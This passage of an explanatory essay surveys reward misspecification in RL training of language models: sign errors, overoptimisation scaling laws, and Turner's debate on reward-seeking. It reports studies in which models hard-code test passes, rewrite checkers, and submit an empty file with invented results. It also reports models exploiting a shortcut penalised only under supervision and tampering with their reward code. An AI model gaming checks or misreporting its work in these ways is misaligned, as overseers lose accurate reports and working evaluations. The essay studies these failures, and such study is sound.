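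Their method, TOPR, keeps the full weight on right answers and multiplies the weight on each wrong answer by π/μ, capped at one. This restores the limit on how far training pushes down wrong answers, because a wrong answer's weight shrinks as the model becomes less likely to give it. TOPR kept improving the model on GSM8K and almost doubled its accuracy on MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

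They then varied the baseline to see how much weight right answers should have. With rewards of ±1 and a dataset in which half the answers are right, a baseline of 0.8 leaves a weight of 0.2 on each right answer and 1.8 on each wrong one, so right answers carry 10% of the total weight. TOPR did best when this share was about 10% to 20%, whether right answers made up a tenth or half of the data. This finding favours putting most of the weight on wrong answers, whereas Arnal and colleagues lowered the baseline, which shifts weight towards right ones. A likely explanation is that TOPR already reduces the weight on mistakes the model no longer makes, so the extra weight falls on those it still makes.

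### Right answers only or wrong answers only

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) used on-policy training to train one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its right answers, with a reward of 1, and another only on its wrong answers, with a reward of −1. Both copies were trained on the same 7,500 MATH problems, with eight attempts at each. The table gives the percentage of test problems the models solved in one attempt, and at least once in 256 attempts. AIME is a difficult maths competition.

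| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

A model trained only on wrong answers solved almost as many problems as a model trained with GRPO when each had a single attempt, and more when each had 256. A model trained only on right answers solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than it had before training. On Qwen3-4B, training on wrong answers raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the model's accuracy in its slower "thinking" mode, while training on right answers brought no improvement.

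These results challenge the sign-reversal view, because the two reward schemes differ only by an offset. Training on right answers alone gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, while training on wrong answers alone gives 0 and −1. Under Zhu and colleagues' definitions, the first loss is −p and the second is 1 − p, where p is the chance of a right answer, so their slopes are identical.

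The individual steps are not the same. Suppose a model gives the right answers A and B 30% of the time each and the wrong answer C 40% of the time. The table shows how one sampled answer changes the logits.

| Step | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only, after sampling A | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Right answers only, after sampling B | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| Wrong answers only, after sampling C | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.6 |
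| Average step under either scheme | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.24 |

Rewarding A lowers the probability of B, although B is also right. If the model happens to sample A more often early on, A becomes more probable, so the model samples it even more often. Penalising C, the wrong answer, raises A and B together, in proportion to the probabilities they already have. Zhu and colleagues explain their results this way. The explanation fits the variety of the models' outputs, which fell quickly during training on right answers and stayed close to its original level during training on wrong ones.

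Real training takes a limited number of these uneven steps, so two schemes with the same average step can produce different results. Zhu and colleagues also departed from the ideal in other ways that may have contributed. They made several updates on each batch of answers, which made the later updates slightly off-policy. They also limited the size of each change and averaged over the tokens in each answer. Their experiment doesn't show how much each of these mattered.

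Performance also declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of training on wrong answers alone. Giving right answers a tenth of their usual weight avoided the decline, and the resulting model solved 76.6% of MATH problems in one attempt and 56.7% of AIME problems within 256 attempts. All the models came from the Qwen family, which is strong at maths before any RL. Training on wrong answers moves probability to whatever the model already favours, so it might work less well for a model with weaker starting knowledge.

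### Dividing by length

The sign of a weight also affects how long a model's answers become. GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the number of tokens in the answer. If a right answer has a weight of +1, each token gets 0.01 in a 100-token answer and 0.001 in a 1,000-token one, so among right answers, training favours short ones. If a wrong answer has a weight of −1, each token in the longer answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in the shorter one, so among wrong answers, training favours long ones.

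Liu, Chen and colleagues identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by DeepSeek, gave steadily longer answers as RL progressed. Liu and colleagues argue that the bias may account for part of this growth, which many readers took as a sign of deeper reasoning. They also found the same division in several open-source versions of PPO, although PPO's mathematical definition doesn't include it.

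An offset can reverse the effect of dividing by length. The division favours short answers if all the weights are positive and long answers if they are all negative. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this bias as minor in GRPO, where positive and negative weights roughly balance, and more serious in GSPO, a variant that works with whole answers. The division doesn't seem to explain differences in accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on right and wrong answers using a corrected version of GRPO, and found the same pattern of results as with the standard version.

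### Negative income and regret

All the objectives so far are averages. Other ways of choosing respond differently to an offset, as the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in a 1951 review of Wald's decision theory. He separated two meanings of "loss", negative income (the payoff with its sign reversed) and regret (how far the payoff falls short of the best one available in the circumstances).

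Suppose someone has to choose between A and B without knowing which of two states the world is in.

| Choice | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Worst payoff | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Someone who wants the best worst-case payoff (the maximin rule) picks B, which guarantees 1. Minimising the worst negative income gives the same answer. Someone who minimises the worst regret picks A, which can fall short of the best available payoff by at most 1.

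Regret is negative income plus an offset, which is 10 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The offset doesn't change which choice is better on average. If state 1 has probability w, the average offset is 10w + (1 − w) for both choices, so A has both the higher average income and the lower average regret whenever w is above 0.1. Under a worst-case rule, the comparison can be between A in one state and B in the other, and then the offsets don't cancel.

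The same issue arises when a developer trains a model to do as well as possible on whichever kind of data it handles worst. Suppose the lowest possible log loss is 0.6 nats on one kind of text and 0.1 on another. If a model's losses are 0.6 and 0.5, training to reduce the highest loss would focus on the first kind, where the model can't improve. Its regret, which is its loss minus the lowest possible loss, is 0 on the first kind and 0.4 on the second, so training to reduce the highest regret would focus on the second.

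### Changing one term of a sum

When an objective has several terms, rescaling can change what is learned unless every term is multiplied by the same factor. In the yes-or-no example, doubling the reward but not the KL penalty raises the best policy's share of "yes" answers from 88% to 98%. Halving the penalty has the same effect. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled their reward model to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 on the starting model's outputs, to keep its scale consistent during training.

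A sign error in the same project had much worse effects. In one task, the researchers trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. They told labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if its tone was cheerful. The intended objective was to maximise

E[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where E[r] is the expected reward from the reward model and π₀ is the starting model. A change to the code then reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole expression would have given −E[r] + β · KL(π‖π₀), which rewards the model for moving away from natural text and would usually produce gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, which cancelled the reversal of that term. The account implies that the program maximised

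−E[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

This objective favours the text that labellers liked least but keeps it fluent. In the yes-or-no example, the same error would make the best policy answer "yes" 12% of the time instead of 88%.

The model soon wrote nothing but sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) calls the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggested that a system like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, would have let a labeller stop the training.

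A correct conversion to a loss reverses the sign of both terms and replaces "maximise" with "minimise". The bug reversed only the reward, and its effects show how much damage an incomplete reversal can do. A more accurate reward would not have helped, because the labellers' judgements were clear and the reward model had learned them well enough to identify the worst text.

### The "loss" that RL code prints

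Even correct RL code usually minimises a quantity called a loss, because the standard software for training neural networks is built to minimise. *Part 3* of OpenAI's Spinning Up tutorials multiplies each action's log-probability by a weight, such as the episode's total reward, and defines the loss as minus the average of these products. The gradient of this loss is the negative of the policy gradient, but only if the data come from the current policy. The tutorials' *Extra Material* warns that this is not a loss in the usual supervised-learning sense.

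The loss has the right slope, but its value doesn't measure performance. Suppose correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and the model is correct with probability p. The program then prints about −p · log p, since a fraction p of the answers contribute −log p each and the rest contribute nothing. This is 0.05 at p = 0.01, 0.32 at p = 0.2, and 0.09 at p = 0.9, so the printed loss rises sharply when the model improves from 1% to 20% correct.

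Each update lowers the loss on the answers already collected, but the program then collects new answers from the changed policy, so successive printed losses are computed on different answers. If the program keeps updating on the old answers, the loss can go on falling while new answers get no better, and with negative weights it can fall without limit. Developers therefore have to judge progress by the reward on fresh answers. In supervised training, developers can compare the loss on held-out examples from one day to the next because the examples stay the same.

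### Refutations and conditions

Reversing the sign of the whole objective and minimising instead of maximising was harmless in every case. A reward's zero point can matter, though, despite the common assumption that it is arbitrary. When tasks vary in length or the data comes from another policy, adding a constant to the reward for each step or answer can change which behaviour training favours. The other three examples show the conditions under which the two forms are equivalent. Regret shows that the objective has to be an average, the sign bug shows that the sign change has to reach every term, and the printed loss shows that the number has to be the objective itself rather than a stand-in with the same gradient.

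Zhu and colleagues' results are consistent with the theorem about average steps, but they show that the theorem can be a poor guide to where a real training run ends up.

Most of these failures would occur even with a perfect measure of the intended goal, and correcting the arithmetic would remove them. Such a correction would not have stopped the summariser from copying, because its training raised the score its designers meant to raise.

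## How the gap grows with optimisation, under rewards and under losses

Even with the right sign, offset and scale, an objective can give its highest score to something nobody wants. The second dispute is about how much harm this does as optimisation continues, and whether training with a loss avoids that harm.

### A worked example

Suppose a coding model given a bug report writes a real fix with probability 0.30, writes code hard-wired to pass the tests with probability 0.02, and otherwise fails. An automatic grader gives a real fix 0.9 points, hard-wired code 1.0 and a failure 0. To the developers, a real fix is worth 1, hard-wired code −1 and a failure 0.

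Training maximises the grader's score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. As derived earlier, we get the best policy by multiplying each starting probability by e^(score/β) and rescaling the results to sum to 1, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

| β | Real fix | Hard-wired code | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity (no training) | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
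| 1 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1.19 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 2.32 | 0.97 | −0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 3.90 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

At first, optimisation mostly moves probability from failures to real fixes, so the proxy and the true value rise together. The true value peaks at about 0.78, when β is near 0.2. By then failures are rare, and most of the remaining proxy gain comes from replacing real fixes with hard-wired code, which the grader scores 0.1 points higher. As β falls from 0.1 to 0.03, the true value drops by almost a full point while the proxy rises by 0.05, so someone watching only the proxy would see steady but slowing progress.

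The grader's scores have a correlation of 0.81 with the true values on the starting model's answers, so the grader would count as a reasonable proxy under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

Minimising the negated score as a loss, with the same penalty, would give the same table. Other losses behave differently. Suppose the developer kept every answer that scored above zero and fine-tuned the model on those with the usual log loss. Hard-wired code would make up 0.02/0.32, or about 6%, of the training data, and a model that matched the data would write it at that rate however long training continued. The table therefore applies only to losses that restate a score, and conclusions about losses that fit fixed examples need separate evidence.

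### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracking the true value throughout a real training run would take too many human judgements, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

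They optimised in two ways. One was RL with PPO, and the other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases, the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and *a* and *b* for constants fitted to the data, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

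RL: R = d · (a − b · log d)

The constant *a* determines the early gain, and *b* determines how quickly it erodes. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under RL, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

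Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores. In RL, the same *a* fit every size and only *b* changed, so a larger proxy mainly delayed the decline. More training data also raised gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model of any size did little better than chance. A KL penalty improved the gold score no more than stopping early did.

Regressional error from independent, well-behaved noise would shrink the gains in gold reward but never reverse them, so it can't fully explain these curves.

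Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added a missing piece: how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Divergence beyond about log M brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. Each extra nat of useful divergence therefore requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

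They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score each proxy could reach closely followed the square root of log M, which grows by only 40% as M rises from 600 comparisons to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well. They used best-of-n sampling and reweighted stored answers to imitate penalised RL, but they didn't train a policy, so whether the law holds for full RL runs remains open.

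### Gradual and sudden divergence

Skalse and colleagues cited hand-built proxies from an earlier paper, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), as evidence of how often hacking occurs. Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. To study more capable agents, they trained policy networks on each reward, with sizes that differed by a factor of 100 or more. For five of the rewards, larger networks earned less true reward, and in four of those cases the drop came suddenly at a particular size.

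One of the sudden drops occurred in the traffic simulation. Smaller networks let a self-driving car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped it on the on-ramp and blocked the ramp, the same behaviour that Laidlaw and colleagues later reported. In most of the simulations, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated even after training, so checking their correlation would not have revealed the problem.

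More capability didn't always lower the true score. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the true score.

Gao and colleagues, by contrast, had found that a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained against a weak grader that used written criteria. The larger models did better according to a panel of reference graders, but the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew at a similar rate for all three. This may differ from the traffic result because a small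 network couldn't find or carry out the trick of blocking the ramp, whereas models of every size could exploit the weak grader.

The gap between proxy and true reward can also grow gradually within a single training run. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), RL on logic problems used a checker with a loophole, and the gap grew steadily to about 3.5 reward points after 500 steps. With a checker that lacked the loophole, the gap stayed near zero. Both runs used RL, so the comparison isolates the effect of the checker's flaw. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) calculated an exact true reward for every attempt. In every repeat of the experiment, training against one over-lenient checker gave less true reward than training on the exact reward, and the difference was statistically significant in most repeats.

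Predicting when hacking will take over is harder. *SimHack* (2026) defines its onset as the first training step where at least half of the sampled attempts are hacks. In its coding experiments, a model that hacked more often at the start did not necessarily reach that point sooner.

One reason may be that hacking competes with genuine solutions. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that hacked early in training, moved to solving problems properly, and later went back to hacking. To test why, the researchers limited how many correct attempts could contribute to each update. Hacking returned sooner when the limit was lower. The worked example shows a similar effect. Lowering the starting probability of a real fix from 0.30 to 0.03, with failures making up the difference, reduces the policy's true value at a β of 0.1 from 0.69 to −0.29. The grader and the starting rate of hard-wired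 code stay the same.

### Errors that a KL penalty cannot contain

In the worked example, a large enough β keeps the policy away from the harmful region. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied when a KL penalty reliably does this. They model the proxy as the true value plus an error, and show that the penalty's reliability depends on how common very large errors are. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential, and light-tailed otherwise.

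For example, suppose the starting model produces answers whose proxy reward exceeds their true value by at least t points with probability 1/t² (a heavy tail) or e^−t (a light tail). If a new policy raises the probability of such answers to 1/t and otherwise behaves as before, the average proxy reward rises by roughly one point or more, with no improvement in true value.

| Error, t | New probability | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
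|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 1.00 |

If the error has a light tail, gaining the extra point requires about one nat of divergence from the starting model. With a heavy tail, the required divergence falls towards zero, because highly overrated answers weren't very rare to begin with and the policy needs to give them only occasionally. Kwa and colleagues prove that under a heavy tail, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and being no more useful than it. If the true value has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of it, the true value of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

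Their measurements suggested that reward models of the time had light tails, which is the safe case. Starling 7B, an open reward model, scored 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal, which implies a light tail. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have drifted by more than 13 nats to gain less than 0.03 points.

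The theorem about heavy tails shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both reward and KL divergence would grow. They also note that a bounded reward prevents this failure. A loss that can't go below zero also prevents it.

But a bound on the reward doesn't prevent ordinary overoptimisation. The grader in the worked example never gives more than one point, yet the true value of the answers still falls to −1. The reassuring theorem assumes that the grader's errors are independent of true value, but here the worst answers are also the most overrated.

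*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) later proposed a stronger penalty, replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which counts large increases in the probability of rare answers more heavily. It proves that a fixed limit on this divergence also limits the reward, provided that extreme rewards become rare faster than in the 1/t² example. Most implementations still used a KL penalty as of 2026, according to an updated edition of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

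### Overoptimisation with only a loss

If overoptimisation came from RL, DPO should avoid it, because DPO only minimises a loss on people's comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this by training models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of KL penalty. As a stand-in for true quality, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

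With all three losses, quality rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. With weak penalties, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to RL also described these results well, although a simple quadratic in d did about as well. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

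For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the model's accuracy at predicting which summary people preferred had much relationship to the quality of the summaries it wrote.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to answers that don't appear in any comparison. DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two compared answers have changed relative to each other. Suppose a starting model gives answers A and B equal probability, and the data contain one person who preferred A and one who preferred B. The loss is at its minimum whenever A and B remain equally likely, so a policy that gives each of them 50% has the same loss as one that gives each 5% and puts the other 90% on an answer C that nobody has evaluated. In a toy problem with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability onto answers outside the data.

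RL fails somewhat differently. Its reward model scores C whenever the policy writes it, and the danger is that the score is too high, whereas DPO never scores C. Ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations doesn't have DPO's problem, because moving probability from the demonstrated answer to C raises the log loss.

These experiments show that overoptimisation can occur without RL or an explicit reward. They don't settle whether fitting examples is safer than maximising a score, because DPO has the same ideal optimum as penalised RL. Wang and colleagues accordingly group RL and DPO in their survey as methods that optimise a policy strongly against an imperfect proxy.

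### Shortcuts in supervised training

The pneumonia classifiers that Rogero describes are a better test. They were trained on fixed examples with an ordinary supervised loss, and still learned to recognise hospitals as well as disease.

For example, suppose half the training scans come from a hospital where 30% of patients have pneumonia, and half from one where 2% do. A model that ignores the scans and always predicts the overall rate of 16% has an average log loss of 0.44 nats. A model that recognises only which hospital a scan came from, and predicts that hospital's rate, gets 0.35 without learning anything about lungs. Now suppose the developers want to use the model at a third hospital, where the scans look like those from the second but 30% of patients have pneumonia. There, the model that always predicts 16% has a loss of 0.67 nats and the one that recognises hospitals has a loss of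 1.19, so the training that reduced the loss on the original scans increased it at the third hospital.

More data from the same two hospitals wouldn't fix this, because the shortcut works on those scans too. Testing on held-out scans from those hospitals wouldn't reveal the shortcut either.

Amazon's résumé tool failed for the simpler reason that its training examples were biased, so better optimisation would only have made it reproduce that bias more closely.

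In both cases, though, the training data limited what the model could learn. Training on past hiring decisions doesn't involve searching for new kinds of résumé that earn an undeserved top rating. That search could begin later, if applicants learned what the tool rated highly or a developer used its ratings as a reward. Supervised training has its own gap between proxy and goal, but these cases don't show a search for loopholes widening that gap, as can happen in RL.

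### Models with more and less RL

If RL widens the gap more than supervised training does, related models with different amounts of RL should behave differently. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that involve tools such as a command line and offer dishonest shortcuts as well as an honest solution. In one task, the model had to build and evaluate a machine-learning system. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and found that it never loaded the finished system. It then submitted an empty file along with plausible but invented results.

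R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share an architecture and pretraining, provide the most informative comparison. V3's later training focused on supervised fine-tuning, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to RL. V3 took a dishonest shortcut in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The gap was similar in all four families of tasks. On harder versions, where honest work took longer but the shortcuts were the same, the rates were 3.9% for V3 and 22.3% for R1-Zero.

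This comparison holds the base model and the tasks fixed, but not the rest of training, and Thaman doesn't present it as a test of RL alone. R1-Zero had more RL than V3, but it also lacked the supervised examples from which V3 could have learned ordinary good conduct. Either could have caused the difference. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, calls the comparison suggestive evidence from one model family.

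The two models also differ in how much they reason before acting, but *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) suggests that this affects how soon a model exploits a reward more than how much it eventually does so. In one experiment, the reward included a bonus for any answer containing the word "absolutely". Models that reasoned first exploited the bonus sooner, but those that didn't also ended up using the word in almost every answer.

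Other developers' models show the same pattern, with GPT-4o at 0.9% and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at 11.8%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, though they were also trained with RL. In this sample, models trained heavily with RL tended to hack more, but other parts of training can evidently offset this. The benchmark tests finished models, so it can't show how the gap grew during training.

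In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text for language models. Some of these environments have an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers want. Çağatan and Zhao tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters before and after RL on the observed reward.

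Before RL, the models did badly on both the observed and hidden rewards, with no comparable gap between the two. In one environment, a simplified boat race, the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles around a track. After RL, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters stepped on and off a single arrow, which earned them an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. In another environment, a shortcut is penalised only when a supervisor is present. The largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 there and a hidden reward of about 25.

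The same models had no such gap before RL, so RL produced it. But the gap can widen without any loss of true value. In the supervisor environment, the largest model's hidden reward improved a lot during training, and its observed reward rose even more.

The boat race also isn't a typical case of over-optimising a proxy. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the task, for a hidden reward of 48 and an observed reward of 24. That observed reward was slightly higher than the trick earned. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to poor exploration, because the models found the trick at once and never tried a full lap. If they are right, a more thorough search for observed reward would have improved the hidden reward too. In the supervisor environment, prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed a similar outcome. The study reports no supervised training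 for comparison, so it doesn't show whether a loss would have done better.

Two 2026 studies come closer by using both kinds of training on one task. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its test in another, and let them edit both. A model could pass by solving the puzzle, changing it to an easier one, or rewriting the test to accept anything. With RL alone, two of eight models learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzles.

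The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before starting RL. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. The fine-tuned models almost never cheated, as one would expect from training them to match data with so little cheating. RL then amplified the cheating. Two models that had not cheated under RL alone ended up cheating more than 96% of the time, and as cheating spread, some models stopped solving puzzles they had been able to solve. Llama 3.1 8B's cheating rate stayed near zero throughout.

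Here the model learned a rare behaviour from the examples through the supervised loss, and the reward then made it dominant. A developer who checked only the fine-tuned model would have seen almost nothing wrong, and might have blamed the reward for the behaviour after examining only the RL stage.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) compared the two kinds of training on a version of the same task. Models trained with RL on the flawed test quickly learned to exploit it, whereas models trained with supervised fine-tuning cheated little. This is the most direct evidence that fitting examples is safer, but the supervised models also barely improved at the puzzles, and in the worked example a policy that has hardly moved from its starting point also looks safe. Separating the effect of the method from the effect of how far it moved the model would require comparing supervised and RL-trained models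 that had improved at the puzzles by the same amount.

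## Whether a system trained on a reward comes to pursue the reward

A model that cheats on a test may be choosing whatever it expects to score well, or it may be repeating a trick that training happened to strengthen. The two would behave the same way on that test but could differ elsewhere. A learned trick appears mainly in situations like those where it worked before, whereas a model that chooses actions for their score could do anything its grader would reward.

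Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce models that pursue reward. Others think it can, and in 2026 researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure whether it does.

### Reward as a signal that changes a network

REINFORCE uses the reward only to scale each training step. The network doesn't need to receive the reward as an input or represent it. *Physics of RL* gives the extreme case of a model that has memorised a good action for every training situation, and so gets a high reward without representing reward.

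Turner concludes that reward shapes a network but doesn't describe what the trained network aims for. In one example, a person presses a button to reinforce an agent whenever it puts trash in a bin. At those moments the network is processing information about trash and bins, so training strengthens the link between seeing trash and picking it up. The agent may later learn what the button does, but its training hasn't given it a reason to press it. If the agent aims to get trash into bins, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead.

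Training selects for reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, so the resulting policy need not seek reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours getting reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a video-game agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

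There are also proofs that some RL algorithms converge to the policy with the highest reward. Turner objects that the proofs assume exploration that no real agent carries out. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so a real agent may never discover that tampering with its reward would increase it.

Turner limited the 2022 argument to policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, and allowed that an agent might care about reward as a secondary aim, as some people do. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the online writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. A related objection is that even a policy-gradient algorithm, which does no planning itself, could train a network that learns to make plans aimed at reward. Turner's argument therefore shows that reward-seeking doesn't follow from the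 definition of RL, but it doesn't show how often reward-seeking happens.

### Four meanings of "loss"

Turner makes a similar argument about losses, and says that it applies equally to rewards. People use "loss" to mean both the calculation a computer carries out during training and the mathematical function it implements. They also speak of a loss that represents a goal, as in "a loss aligned with writing good novels", and of an agent that wants to minimise its loss.

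Turner accepts the word for the calculation or the function, but would stop saying that a loss is aligned with a goal. If the goal is to write good novels, the phrase could mean that a model gets a low loss only if it has written a good novel, or that training on the loss produces a model that writes good novels. The first could be true without the second, for example if training never found such a model. Turner would rather ask how developers want the model to think and act, and why a given loss would produce that.

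Saying that an agent wants to minimise its loss is also ambiguous. It could want a low number in the computer memory that stores the loss, or it could want its predictions to be accurate. If it could edit that memory, it would have a reason to overwrite the number only in the first case.

Some commenters defended the usage that Turner criticises. One pointed out that gradient descent tends to correct any behaviour that gets a high loss, so checking whether bad behaviour would get a high loss is useful. Another wanted to distinguish cases where the reward favours the wrong behaviour from cases where it favours the right behaviour but the model acquires a different aim. The boat-racing agent is an example of the first, and a different reward could have fixed it. The agent that ran to the right already had a correct reward, so the remedy would be to train it on levels with the coin in other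 places.

### Satisfying an objective and pursuing it

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) criticise a related belief, the "objective satisfaction assumption", that a trained model achieves the best possible value of its objective. Here "best possible" means the best that any function could achieve, including functions the model's network can't represent, over all the situations the model will meet in use, including those absent from its training data. They define the assumption for both losses and rewards.

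A trained model's shortfall from the lowest possible loss has three parts. Suppose the lowest possible loss in use is 0.60. The best model that a certain network can represent has a loss of 0.62, so the approximation error is 0.02. The model that best fits the training data has a loss of 0.67 in use, so the estimation error is 0.05. Training stops before reaching that model, at a loss of 0.70, so the optimisation error is 0.03. The total shortfall is 0.10, and the assumption holds only if the total is zero.

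The optimisation error can be negative, because a model that stops training early may do better in use than one that fits the training data perfectly. Maier and colleagues state that none of the three errors can be negative, but their conclusion still holds, since the total can't be negative and will almost never be exactly zero.

They consider estimation error the most serious, because a finite dataset changes the objective. For example, pneumonia classifiers learned to recognise hospitals.

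Few engineers would defend the assumption in this strict form, and Maier and colleagues note that the errors are well known. Showing that the assumption is false also doesn't answer Turner's question. A memorised table of good actions could satisfy the objective on every training task without pursuing reward, and a chess program that searches for winning moves pursues a win but can still lose.

### Turner on reward hacking

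By 2025, language models were cheating on tasks often enough that people asked Turner whether the 2022 argument had been wrong. Turner replied in December that hard-coding the answers to unit tests is gaming a specification and doesn't show that a model values the grader's score. Turner defines a reward optimiser as a system that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

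A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may just mean "to do well", or it may be repeating what it has read about AI. It may also want reward as a means to another goal, or for its own sake.

Turner's main experimental evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues. They trained versions of Anthropic's Claude on a series of tasks that could be gamed, starting with flattery, and then gave them a chance to edit the code that computed their reward. The models tampered with this code in fewer than one in 500 of about 33,000 trials. Turner takes this as evidence that trained systems mostly don't pursue the reward signal. But training had never included this kind of tampering, so the few cases also show that gaming easier tasks can occasionally lead to it.

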